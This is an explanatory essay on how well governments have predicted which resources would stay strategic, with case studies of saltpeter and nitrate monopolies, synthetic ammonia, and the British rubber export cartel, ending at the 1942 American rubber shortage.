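# How well governments have predicted which resources would stay strategic

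## What it means to bet that a resource will stay strategic

Governments have long hoarded, monopolised and fought over materials such as nitrates, rubber and uranium because they believed these would stay vital and scarce for decades. Enough time has passed to ask how often they were right. The United States completed the sale of its federal helium system in June 2024 (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury*, 2024). In October 2026 it declared helium a critical material (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing*, 2026).

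A strategic resource is an input that matters greatly to a state's economy or military and whose supply a rival could cut or dominate. A bet on such a resource is a costly public commitment that is worthwhile only if a forecast about the resource comes true. Stockpiles, monopolies, laws and export controls are all bets. Selling a reserve is also a bet, because the government is forecasting that it will be able to buy what it needs later.

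### Importance, externality and nationalization

People who use the word "strategic" often mean only that an army needs the thing. Others mean that nothing can replace it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, found both usages too loose to guide policy and proposed a formula:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport contributes more to growth than high-end fashion does, so it scores higher.

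An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. A factory saves money by buying all its nitrate from the cheapest foreign port, but if a war closes the port, the whole country bears the loss. The factory has no reason to pay for protection against that loss, but the state does. The externality factor measures how badly firms, or separate branches of the military, would look after the asset on their own. Even nuclear weapons can score low on it, since governments already give them full attention.

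In this formula, nationalization means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research brings large benefits that private investors cannot capture, but rival countries benefit too, which lowers its strategic level.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because each is necessary. The M240 machine gun is essential equipment for infantry platoons, but most nations can easily build or buy one, so its externality, and therefore the product, is close to zero. Adding the factors would hide this. Suppose one asset scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has the higher sum (1.9 against 1.5) but the lower product (0.081 against 0.125).

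The externality can take at least three forms, which Ding and Dafoe call strategic logics.

The cumulative logic covers assets whose makers gain from experience, scale or an early start, so that latecomers struggle to enter. Aircraft engines are the standard example. Chinese firms still lagged behind the leading producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite government support. The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military, such as the railroads that let American workers move, manufacturers grow and food reach distant cities. The dependency logic covers essential inputs that have few substitutes and whose supply an adversary could interrupt. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade cut Germany off from that supply.

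Ding and Dafoe's own examples, with the factors simplified to present or absent, show how an important asset can still fall short.

| Logic | Important, no externality | Important, with an externality that nations share | Important, with an externality that favours one nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, the 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
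| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

One asset can follow several logics at once, and these can conflict. Churchill faced this conflict when he considered converting the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, a gain under the infrastructure logic, but Britain had abundant coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

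Many of the entries have dates, which matter more for forecasting than the formula does. Ding and Dafoe list nitrates as strategic from 1914 to 1918, railroads from 1850 to 1890 and radar from 1930 to 1945. They call these ranges rough, and others could draw them differently. Railroads remained in use after 1890, but on this account great powers could no longer win or lose a special advantage through them. Steel followed the same course. Its production methods became standard and spread between countries, so a state gained less by protecting its own mills.

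### How dependence ends

The dependency logic comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which defined a country's dependence as the part of its well-being that its trading partners could take away. The volume of trade does not determine how large that part is. A country that buys all its tin from one neighbour barely depends on that neighbour if it could switch suppliers next month, but it may depend heavily on a supplier that sells it a small amount of something irreplaceable.

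Economists have only recently computed trade leverage on a large scale. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) modelled what would happen if each of the 3,160 pairs among eighty economies stopped trading, with buyers and sellers shifting some of their business elsewhere. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other. If Vietnam and China stopped trading, Vietnam would lose about a tenth of its economic activity and China a fraction of a percent. These results are good evidence that leverage exists and is lopsided. They are not evidence of how long it lasts, because the model estimates the loss from a rupture today and holds prices fixed, while higher prices are one of the main things that bring new mines and materials into use.

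Substitution, which means replacing an input with another material, process or design, or using less of it, has upset many wartime plans. A VoxEU column on the economist Mancur Olson recounts the American bombing of Schweinfurt, where factories held about half of Germany's capacity to make ball bearings, which Allied analysts had judged essential. Between August and October 1943 the US Army Air Forces largely destroyed the factories and lost many aircraft and crew, with almost no observed effect on German war production. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. They switched to plain bearings in those places, kept the remaining ball bearings for the uses that needed them, and rebuilt capacity at dispersed sites.

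Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of the calories its people ate. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their early-war rate, yet calories per person stayed about constant. Olson concluded from this that, for any good, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". A rich economy puts almost every input to some trivial uses, which it can give up first.

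He also said that the argument holds best when the economy is wealthy and the interruption is partial. Germany lost Romania's oilfields in August 1944 while Allied bombers were hitting its synthetic oil plants, and by December the planners of the Ardennes offensive were counting on captured Allied fuel. Germany was already relying on synthetic oil as a substitute and had no other ready.

New supply can end a dependence even if use doesn't change. In the late 1980s, producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were beginning to reduce American reliance on Japan for some kinds of machine tools. Demand can also fall because the activity behind it shrinks, as happens with the ingredients of explosives when a war ends.

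The bottleneck, meaning the input or production step whose relief would raise output most at a given time, can also move. The U.S. Department of Energy says that the United States has abundant helium deposits but that limited refining capacity and slow permitting hold production down. A government that secured more gas fields but built no refineries would gain little helium. A shift in the bottleneck is easy to miss because the resource is still in use and still scarce, even though control of it has passed to whoever owns a different part of the supply chain.

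### Three tests and two errors

Ding and Dafoe's formula describes a resource at one moment. Judging a forecast requires assessing the resource again at the end of the period over which the state expected to benefit from its commitment. Three tests can be used for this. They draw on Ding and Dafoe's ideas but are not theirs.

- The need test is whether important uses still required the resource when the bet's horizon ended.
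- The scarcity test is whether supply stayed concentrated and good substitutes stayed absent.
- The control test is whether the state that made the bet gained the protection or leverage it expected.

American law covers the first two tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Are Critical Minerals and Materials?* explains that, under the Energy Act of 2020, the Secretary of Energy can designate a non-fuel material as critical if it has a high risk of supply disruption and serves an essential function in energy technology. The definition does not cover the control test, which is whether the government can do anything useful about the risk.

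An invented case shows why need and scarcity have to be tested separately. A state uses 1,000 tonnes a year of a metal for turbine blades. A rival mines 9,000 of the 10,000 tonnes produced worldwide each year. The state expects the supply to stay at risk for twenty years, so it buys a reserve of 3,000 tonnes at $50,000 a tonne, for $150 million. The high price draws in miners elsewhere. Twenty years later, the rival still mines 9,000 tonnes a year, but other countries mine 21,000, and the price has dropped to $20,000 a tonne. The bet passes the need test because the state now uses 2,000 tonnes a year. It fails the scarcity test because the rival's share of output has fallen from 90 to 30 percent. The reserve is now worth $60 million, a loss that a correct forecast of demand alone would not have predicted.

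A state can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is treating a resource as strategic when it is not, or after it has stopped being so. A missed alarm is failing to treat a resource as strategic before a shortage or cutoff shows that it is.

Ding and Dafoe found both in American policy of the 1980s, when officials and industry groups drew up many lists of critical technologies. In 1986 the government designated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that several countries could make, and the limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Japan did dominate American imports of a few specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, and a narrower policy would have focused on those.

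The missed alarm concerned rayon fibre. In November 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of a fibre that missile and rocket makers needed, announced that it was closing. Supplies would have run out before another source could be certified, so officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. Because Avtex was a domestic firm, the episode also shows that depending on a supplier can be dangerous even when no foreign enemy is involved.

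Ding and Dafoe accept that these cases illustrate their framework more than they prove it. They count a designation as wrong when the framework would have excluded it, so the cases can hardly count against the framework. They also note that Japan's later economic troubles removed the long-term danger in machine tools, regardless of what American officials had done. Judging designations by their outcomes avoids the circularity but introduces hindsight, because a sensible precaution can look foolish if the war it was meant for never came. Overlooking a strategic resource is also easier to detect than stockpiling an unimportant one, since a shortage exposes the first mistake within weeks, while an unneeded stockpile can seem prudent for decades.

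### Insurance and leverage

How the control test applies depends on the state's motive. Some bets are meant to insure against a cutoff, while others are meant to gain leverage, the ability to make another state comply by threatening its supply. Hirschman called these the "supply effect" and the "influence effect". In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the economist Eichengreen summarises the first as using trade to build stocks and secure reliable partners, and the second as using trade to make others vulnerable.

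A stockpile that is never used has not necessarily failed, just as a household whose home never burns down has not wasted its insurance premiums. A stockpile can even prevent the event it insures against, because an embargo against a well-stocked country achieves little. According to *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, Nichols and Zeckhauser showed in 1976 that a reserve with this deterrent effect is a public good. Everyone in the country benefits from it, so private firms hold too little. This is a sound reason for governments to hold stocks, but it also makes their success hard to judge, because a stockpile that deterred an embargo and one that was never needed may leave identical records. Failure is clearer when a reserve turns out to be too small or in the wrong form, or contains a material that its users have since replaced.

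Leverage fails in a different way from stockpiling, which gives rivals little reason to change their industries. When a state threatens to withhold a material, its targets have a strong reason to end that leverage. As Eichengreen points out, Hirschman's framework predicts that countries under pressure will build their own supply.

Leverage can also fall faster than market shares suggest. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant power that coerces other countries through trade and finance. Its power grows disproportionately as it nears control of an input's entire supply, so the paper estimates that targeted diversification would give other countries much of the security they seek. In the invented metal market, for example, if the dominant miner's share of 10,000 tonnes falls from 90 to 80 percent, the supply available from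 everyone else doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. The model also implies that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to reduce their dependence on it. A government that bets on leverage therefore has to forecast both whether the resource will stay strategic and how hard its own threats will push other countries to find alternatives.

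AI policy now raises the same question. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, and governments restrict exports of advanced chips because they expect compute to stay necessary, scarce and controllable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says the strength of such controls depends on switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, and warns that in the longer term they encourage stockpiling, substitution and parallel supply chains.

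## Saltpeter and nitrates, from royal monopolies to synthetic ammonia

Gunpowder can burn inside a closed gun barrel because its main ingredient, saltpeter (potassium nitrate), supplies the oxygen that the charcoal and sulfur need. Most later explosives and propellants also rely on nitrogen compounds, which carry oxygen in a similar way and release energy as their nitrogen atoms pair up into gas. Crops also need nitrogen to build proteins. Nitrogen gas makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but its atoms are bound so tightly that most plants cannot use it. Before the twentieth century, chemists could not convert it on a useful scale either. Armies, and later farmers, therefore depended on certain soils and a few large deposits for fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen already combined with other elements.

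### England's saltpetermen and the turn to Bengal

Charcoal and sulfur were cheap in Tudor England, but as much as 90 percent of saltpeter came from abroad when Elizabeth I took the throne in 1558, according to a *Reviews in History* review of David Cressy's *Saltpeter*. Her government feared that a religiously divided Europe might stop selling it, so it licensed collectors, known as saltpetermen, to dig wherever they could find saltpeter, mainly in stables, dovecotes and cellars, whether or not the owners agreed. By the end of her reign in 1603, they supplied up to half of the kingdom's annual needs.

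The policy was meant to guard against a cutoff in supply, and much of the harm it did was political. One Oxfordshire collector, desperate to meet his quota, let his workers dig up churches. In 1641 Parliament listed the "vexation and oppression" of the saltpetermen among its grievances against Charles I. The digging also never produced enough saltpeter. In the 1630s the king struggled to reach a target of 288 tons a year, and only imports could keep the royal powder mills at full capacity.

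India was already a better source of saltpeter. In 1624 the commissioners of the navy advised buying it there, as the Dutch were doing, according to The Tribune (2000), an Indian newspaper. The East India Company, the chartered company that ran England's trade with Asia, imported small amounts at first. Under Charles II (1660–1685), its imports exceeded 1,000 tons in several years, and the crown no longer needed the saltpetermen. By then saltpeter mattered more than ever, but the government's belief that it had to come from English soil was out of date.

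Most Indian saltpeter came from Bihar, a region up the Ganges from Bengal. Frey (2009), in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*, explains that Bihar alone combined the right climate with cheap labour, firewood and a navigable river. Europeans could not compete, and by the 1790s almost all the German states had given up trying to make their own saltpeter because the Indian product was better and cost about a third as much.

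Until the 1750s, Indian rulers and merchants controlled India's saltpeter trade. The ruler's chief merchant sold to a small group of licensed buyers, and the merchants of Patna, Bihar's capital, refused to let the European companies play them off against one another. When a rumour spread that the Mughal emperor might cut off sales to Christian powers, prices at Patna roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the rumour died away.

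The British East India Company took over the saltpeter monopoly in Bengal and Bihar by conquest. After its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the new ruler of Bengal granted the Company a perpetual monopoly in both regions. Company troops defeated a Dutch expedition in 1759. From 1758 to 1763, British ships carried almost all the saltpeter sent from India to Europe.

Frey estimates that Britain gained control of 70 percent of the world's saltpeter production. The estimate compares Indian output of about 6,750 tons a year in the 1770s with about 2,800 tons everywhere else. Both numbers are rough, and the Indian total includes saltpeter from states that the East India Company did not rule. The evidence on exports is firmer. European ships took about 4,500 tons a year from India in that decade, 90 percent of it through Calcutta, the Company's port.

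France felt the effects during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when its mills made about 725 tons of gunpowder a year, roughly half of what the government thought it needed. After the war, Britain let the French and Dutch buy saltpeter again, in quantities the Company set, but withdrew the right when both countries intervened in the American Revolution. Frey argues that Britain wanted revenue and dependent customers more than it wanted to cut off its rivals' supply. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of coercion, a dominant supplier benefits from similar restraint.

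The state gained far more from the monopoly than the Company did. In most years of the 1770s the Company lost money on saltpeter, and a law of 1791 forced it to sell to the government for less than a third of the shipping cost. Between 1793 and 1809 it delivered about 25,000 tons to the Ordnance Office, which supplied the army and navy, and an equal amount to private mills, and lost £436,000. The directors gave up the monopoly with relief in 1811 but resumed it two years later because producers in India resisted an open market. This is an example of Ding and Dafoe's externality, since the security benefits went to Britain as a whole and the Company would not have paid for them by choice.

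Those benefits were large. From 1808 to 1811 the Royal Navy delivered 60 million cartridges to Spanish guerrillas fighting Napoleon, while Russia produced 16 million in preparing for his 1812 invasion. Frey accepts that saltpeter was only part of the reason. Britain also had factories, credit and ships, and its navy controlled access to southern Italy's sulfur.

### France's answer, 1775

From 1665 the French crown leased its powder monopoly to financiers, whose interests matched the state's badly, according to Bret (1994) in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*. The financiers made huge profits, notably on hunting powder and exports, while the treasury received almost nothing and the artillery and navy went short. They also made good profits importing saltpeter from India, but this left France dependent on foreigners for a military necessity. Bret counts the powder shortage among the causes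 of France's defeat in 1763.

On 1 July 1775 the finance minister, Turgot, replaced the lease with a state administration, the Régie des Poudres. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier was one of its four directors. He and his colleagues sent 33 questions to their regional officers to collect what practitioners knew, and sent a former officer of the French East India Company to study production in India. They also backed an Academy of Sciences prize for research on how saltpeter forms. The Academy planned to award the prize in 1778 but did not receive good enough entries until 1782.

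The directors hoped above all for artificial saltpeter. Nobles, chemists and even villages set up works to make it, with limited success. Output increased anyway, because the administration taught collectors to get more from the sources they already had. According to Frey, French production rose from 881 tons in 1776 to 1,812 tons in 1788, and by then the country held enough gunpowder for about two years of war. France still bought several shiploads of Indian saltpeter a year for its best artillery powder.

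Historians disagree about how well the reformed industry coped after war with Britain began in 1793. Frey writes that emergency collection sustained output for only three years, after which the industry collapsed and left Napoleon begging for ammunition in Italy. Cressy's history, as Reviews in History summarises it, credits the reformed industry with meeting the needs of revolutionary France. Bret finds that the powder service came through the Revolution without serious disruption. Frey has a reason to stress French shortages, since he argues that saltpeter helped make Britain a superpower. Even on his account, the British monopoly hampered France but did not stop it from fighting Britain for most of two decades with little or no Indian saltpeter. French soldiers had perhaps a third as many cartridges as British ones, and their generals relied more on massed artillery and the bayonet.

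### The embargo of 1861

Britain next used saltpeter as a weapon against the United States. Osborne notes in *Britain rescinds its Trent Affair restrictions on the export of saltpeter* that British India was an important source for the Union, the northern side in the American Civil War. Late in 1861 the Union government sent Lammot du Pont, of the gunpowder-making family, to England to buy a year's supply, about three million pounds by weight. While he was at sea, an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys.

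The size of du Pont's purchases had already worried British officials, who wondered whether the Union was stocking up for a war with Britain. *Lincoln's Diplomatic Dilemma* (Thuersam, 2018) excerpts a 1964 article by the historians Hancock and Wilkinson, which quotes a memorandum that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wrote on 30 November. Palmerston asked whether the government would not be "laughed to scorn as unfit to conduct the affairs of the country" if British soldiers died by British gunpowder. He added that withholding supplies might shorten the war and restore shipments of Southern cotton. Britain halted saltpeter exports and, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Trent Affair*, demanded the envoys' release.

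President Lincoln released them, and Britain lifted the restrictions on 5 February 1862. The embargo was only one of several pressures on Lincoln. Britain was also preparing warships and sending troops to Canada, and du Pont expected France to take Britain's side. Lincoln's government was already fighting one war and had good reason to avoid another, even if its powder magazines had been full. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the embargo made a war with Britain look more dangerous.

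It was also too short to change where Americans bought their saltpeter. Frey reports that the value of India's saltpeter exports tripled to £600,000 at the start of the Civil War and reached £900,000 before it ended. The Union finished the war with more gunpowder than it could use. Hagley, the museum and library that keeps the DuPont company's records, notes that the government sold the surplus from 1866 to 1874, which lowered prices and hurt manufacturers. DuPont had developed a "soda" blasting powder that used sodium nitrate instead of Indian saltpeter, but it became important only long after the war.

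### Chile's nitrate fortune

The world's major deposits of sodium nitrate lay in the desert on South America's Pacific coast. Peru began mining them in the 1830s and 1840s, largely with British capital, so British investors were financing competition with Britain's own monopoly. In 1859 Peru exported nearly $1.5 million of nitrate, and Britain bought more than half. Much of the rest went to France and Germany, which had once bought from India.

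India was still exporting saltpeter in the early twentieth century. In 1904–1905 northern India alone exported about 19,400 tons, more than four times what European ships had carried from the whole country each year in the 1770s. By then most of it went to farms, industry and fireworks makers, and nobody could win a war by withholding it. Cressy's *Saltpeter* (2013) dates the decline of Britain's dependence on saltpeter to the new chemical explosives of the late Victorian period. Those explosives still needed nitrogen, but manufacturers could get it from Chilean nitrate.

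Chile owned little of this desert in the 1870s. The richest deposits were in the Peruvian province of Tarapacá. Others were in Bolivia, around the port of Antofagasta, where a Chilean company with British investors ran the main works. In 1878 Bolivia imposed a new export tax on the company despite a treaty with Chile that ruled out such increases. Chile occupied the port in February 1879, and the War of the Pacific followed. When the fighting ended in 1883 and 1884, Chile held both territories and had a near-monopoly on natural sodium nitrate.

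The Chilean government left nitrate production to private companies and taxed their exports. The duties supplied roughly 5 percent of its revenue in 1880, a third in 1885 and half in 1890, and they stayed near half in most years until the end of the First World War.

Chile had a near-monopoly on nitrates, but before 1914 it supplied only a little over half of all fixed nitrogen, because gasworks and coke ovens sold ammonia as a by-product. Farmers could often use either, which weakened Chile's hold on the market. From 1884 onwards, Chilean producers also agreed several times to restrict output and raise prices, which rewarded anyone who could find an alternative.

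DuPont made a smaller bet of the same kind. It began buying Chilean nitrate mines in 1909, and Hagley's *History of DuPont in Chile* credits them with a cheaper and more reliable supply, which helped greatly when the First World War raised demand. The company closed the mines in 1931, after a collapse of the Chilean industry that Hagley describes as almost overnight, though Chile's share of the world's fixed nitrogen had shrunk throughout the 1920s. Chile still produced about three million tonnes of nitrate in 1929, close to its record, but output then fell by more than three-quarters in four years, as the Depression cut demand and synthetic producers kept most of the remaining market. By the early 1930s Chile supplied about a tenth of the world's fixed nitrogen.

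### Crookes's warning

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world's wheat eaters would run short of food. He reasoned that their numbers were growing while little good wheat land remained unused. If farmers planted all of it, the extra harvest would cover population growth only until 1931. After that, each acre would have to yield more, which required nitrogen fertilizer, and Chile's nitrate deposits could not last long at the rate of use he thought necessary. He called on chemists to take nitrogen from the air and suggested using cheap electricity from waterfalls such as Niagara.

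Crookes was right that demand for fixed nitrogen would outgrow what Chile could supply. By 1913, eighteen years before the date he had given, chemists had learned to fix nitrogen from the air on an industrial scale.

Farmers in Canada, Argentina, Australia and elsewhere planted wheat on far more land than he had thought possible, and in 1931 they faced a glut and ruinously low prices. Chile's deposits did not run out, and companies still mine them. His preferred technology reached the market first, at Norwegian hydroelectric works from 1905, but it used so much power that a different process soon overtook it.

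The famine Crookes warned of never came, but that alone does not refute him, because he said chemistry could prevent the shortage. The wheat glut of 1931 is stronger evidence against him, because it came more from new wheat land than from synthetic fertilizer. Britain also did not back his warning with investment, and it had no synthetic ammonia plant when war came sixteen years later.

### Synthetic ammonia and the blockade

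In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen to form ammonia under high pressure, with a catalyst to speed up the reaction. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned the experiment into an industrial process, and BASF opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913. Any industrial country could get nitrogen from the air and produce hydrogen using coal and water. The scarce inputs were now energy, machinery that could withstand the pressure, and the knowledge of how to run it. A state without natural nitrate deposits could develop these at home.

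Germany had this protection only in part in August 1914. Its one synthetic ammonia plant made fertilizer, and it still got about half of its fixed nitrogen from Chile. Explosives makers needed nitric acid, and nobody was yet converting ammonia to nitric acid on the scale the war would require. The general staff had planned for a short war, failed to foresee this need, and had not stockpiled nitrate for a long one.

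The British blockade stopped the Chilean shipments within months. Chile was neutral and would have sold to either side, but the Royal Navy controlled the route, so Chile could not decide who received the nitrate even though it owned the deposits. Stocks that the German army captured at Antwerp replaced some of the lost supply. BASF agreed that autumn to build the missing conversion step, had it working on a large scale in 1915, and opened a second, much larger ammonia works at Leuna in 1917. By the end of the war, synthetic ammonia supplied about half of Germany's fixed nitrogen. If war had come in 1909, Germany would have had no synthetic ammonia plant to expand.

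The blockade therefore did not leave the German army without ammunition, but it did serious harm. The army took nitrogen that would have gone to farms, and fertilizer use fell by about half. Together with the loss of farm workers, horses and imported food, this reduced harvests and contributed to widespread hunger. Germany had few of the trivial uses of nitrogen that Olson expected a rich economy to give up first, so maintaining the ammunition supply meant producing less food.

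### The plants at Muscle Shoals

The National Defense Act of June 1916, passed ten months before the United States entered the war, provided $20 million for plants that would end the country's dependence on Chilean nitrate. The government built two of them around Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where the Tennessee River could supply hydroelectric power. Nitrate Plant No. 1 used an American version of the ammonia process, which engineers never got to run reliably. Nitrate Plant No. 2 used an older method that consumed far more electricity. It made its first ammonium nitrate in late November 1918, about two weeks after the armistice.

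Twenty-nine months had passed since Congress approved the money, and ships had kept bringing nitrate from Chile throughout. The country never had to rely on the plants, which would not have been ready if the route had closed in 1917. They stood mostly idle while politicians argued over who should own them, until the Tennessee Valley Authority, a new federal agency, took over the site in 1933.

The government's Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory, which opened in Washington in 1919, was a cheaper part of the programme with a more lasting result. It improved the catalyst and equipment for making ammonia, as Kativa recounts in a history of American chemists in the war. Private companies in the United States and Europe built many ammonia plants during the 1920s. The plants gave the United States the domestic supply that Congress had wanted and ended the scarcity that had justified Muscle Shoals.

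### How the bets score

The end dates below are judgements, because most of these positions weakened over years.

| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's saltpetermen | Passed | Failed once Indian imports grew | Partly passed: up to half of needs | About 1560 to 1660 |
| Britain's Bengal monopoly | Passed | Passed until South American nitrate displaced it | Passed: rivals went short but kept fighting | 1758 to about 1870 |
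| France's powder administration | Passed | Passed | Partly passed: output doubled, wartime supply disputed | 1775 to at least 1795 |
| Britain's embargo on the United States | Passed | Passed | Unclear: the Union yielded under several pressures | Late 1861 to February 1862 |
| Chile's conquest of the nitrate desert | Passed | Passed until synthetic ammonia spread | Passed for revenue, failed for leverage | About 1880 to 1920 |
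| American nitrate plants | Passed | Failed during the 1920s | Failed: no output before the armistice | Never |

Every bet was right that nitrates would still be needed, and the world uses far more fixed nitrogen today than in 1914. But a government that had forecast demand perfectly in 1900 would still have overestimated the long-term value of Chile's desert. The Bengal monopoly lasted longest, about 110 years, and the advantage Chile gained by conquest lasted about 40. Both depended on a natural source that rivals could not replace until they found another deposit or process.

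Fixed nitrogen no longer limits how much propellant armies can buy. By 2025 European manufacturers were short of nitrocellulose, which they make from cotton or wood fibre. That year the German arms company Rheinmetall moved to buy a nitrocellulose producer, Hagedorn-NC, to secure more of it.

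## Natural rubber, from the British export cartel to synthetic rubber

Sixty years after the saltpeter embargo, Britain again controlled most of the supply of a material that the United States needed and could not produce, this time natural rubber. Nearly all natural rubber comes from the latex, or milky sap, of one Brazilian tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*. In 1900 Brazil, Africa and Central America still supplied the whole world. Planters then established the tree in Southeast Asia, and by the late 1920s wild rubber from Brazil and Africa had less than 5 percent of the market, according to the British report *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*. British companies owned most of the plantations, chiefly in Malaya, and American manufacturers were their largest customers.

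Britain had already used this position in 1914, when it stopped rubber shipments to the United States for two weeks, until the Americans agreed not to re-export it to Germany (Field, 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). In 1922 Britain adopted a longer-term policy of limiting its own exports, expecting this to keep the world price up.

### The Stevenson plan, 1922–1928

Rubber planters were producing too much. Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, later told the House of Commons that in 1922 the world produced about 400,000 tons a year and used 300,000, with a surplus of 110,000 tons already in store (Hansard, 1928). An American syndicate with £50 million was preparing to buy up failing estates.

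A committee under James Stevenson, an adviser to the Colonial Office, at first concluded that restricting exports would fail unless the Dutch East Indies joined. The Dutch refused, but prices stayed low, and in October 1922 the committee recommended going ahead without them. The law bound growers in Malaya and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and many British estates on Dutch territory joined voluntarily, so the plan covered about 75 percent of exports.

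*A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* sets out the export rules. Officials gave each estate a "standard production", an estimate of what it could yield. Every quarter they announced what percentage of that amount the estate could export at a low duty, and charged a prohibitive duty if it exported more. The percentage began at 60 and followed the average London price of the previous quarter. If the price reached 1s 3d a pound (about 30 US cents), the percentage rose by 5 points, and at 1s 6d it rose by 10. If the price fell below 1s, the percentage dropped to 55 and could then fall by 5 more points each quarter until the price recovered.

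*Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926* (Wueschner, 2000) gives New York rubber prices for these years in US cents a pound.

| Year | Low | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 13.6 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| 1923 | 24.8 | 37.1 | 29.6 |
| 1924 | 18.4 | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| 1925 | 34.2 | 123.0 | 72.5 |
| 1926 | 36.8 | 91.0 | 49.4 |
| 1927 | 33.0 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| 1928 | 16.8 | 41.2 | 22.3 |

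For two years the price stayed fairly close to the target. But by the end of 1924 low prices had reduced the export percentage to 50, just before American drivers began switching to low-pressure tyres, which gave a softer ride but needed about two pounds more rubber each. The price more than tripled in the first half of 1925. The rules let the export percentage rise by at most ten points a quarter, so going from 50 to 100 would have taken five quarters. Amery finally overrode the formula and raised the percentage to 100. Manufacturers who had contracted for 1926 rubber at around 4s a pound then saw the price fall to 1s 9d by June.

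Dutch growers did more lasting damage to the plan. Between 1922 and 1927, output rose by 13 percent in Malaya and by 145 percent in the Dutch East Indies, where smallholders increased their production from 17,000 tons to about 100,000. A rubber tree takes five or six years to bear a commercial crop, so this growth came from trees that were already in the ground in 1922. Amery expected the trees Dutch growers had planted since then to increase the damage every year.

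Amery explained to the Commons why a falling share mattered. A group that controls 75 percent of output can reduce world supply by a fifth if it cuts its own production by about 27 percent (Amery rounded this to 30). A group that controls 50 percent has to cut its own by 40 percent, and its rivals get the higher price without cutting anything. Restriction also raised British estates' fixed costs per pound from 3d at full production to about 6d, because they were spread over less rubber.

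Amery said in April 1928 that British control had fallen from 75 percent to about half. An answer he gave in February, also in Hansard (1928), suggests a smaller decline in the Empire's share of output, from 68 percent in 1921 to 57 percent in 1927 (344,000 of 604,000 tons). By April he was defending the decision to end the plan, which gave him a reason to prefer the lower figure, but the British share was falling by both measures.

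The government was slow to act on this. In July 1925 an MP asked Amery to lift the restriction so that British growers could meet more of the new demand. He refused, according to Hansard (1925), because many people had signed contracts on the assumption that the plan would continue. In May 1927 he still saw "no reason to suppose" that the plan would harm British interests in the long run (Hansard, *Rubber output restriction*). When the government announced an inquiry in February 1928, there was panic in the rubber market. In April the prime minister said that the plan would end on 1 November, and the Leader of the Opposition put the losses in stocks and shares at £120 million or more. Amery replied that the plan had inflated those values and that they would have collapsed anyway.

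Defenders of the plan could point to the planters' recovery. One MP said that 21 percent of British rubber companies had paid dividends in 1922 and 95 percent in 1927. The U.S. Commerce Department disputed that the industry had ever needed rescuing, because 46 of the 51 companies that gave it figures had earned dividends by 1922. That is weak evidence, since healthy companies may have been more willing to supply figures. The critics' better argument was that demand was already growing when the plan began and would have raised prices somewhat without it.

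American buyers also tried to escape the plan. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, campaigned against it, urged manufacturers to use reclaimed rubber from old tyres, and asked Congress for $500,000 to look for new growing areas. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia for 99 years. Henry Ford began planting in the Brazilian Amazon in 1928, but a leaf blight killed his trees, and his company eventually lost about $20 million. Saving and reclaiming rubber reduced demand while the plan was in force, but the new plantations came too late. Firestone began in 1926, so his trees could not have produced a commercial crop before the plan ended. Wueschner finds it hard to tell whether Hoover's campaign affected the price.

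In 1934 the producing countries formed a second cartel, this time including the Dutch. It covered about 90 percent of world production, according to The Spectator (1934). The cartel kept Dutch competition from undercutting the price, but it did not protect Malaya's position. Limits on new planting kept Malaya's acreage almost unchanged, and by 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more rubber than Malaya, according to EHM's *The evolving political economy of Malaya's rubber development*.

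### Why the United States ran short in 1942

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all the plantations of Southeast Asia, cutting off 97 percent of the United States' natural rubber supply. American consumption had risen from 591,000 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) in 1939 to 781,259 in 1941. The country's stockpile peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942, as the last ships came in, which was less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate. By the end of 1944 it had fallen to 93,650. Field calculates that the United States would have run out that year without the rubber a joint British and American board sent it from Ceylon, which the Allies still held.

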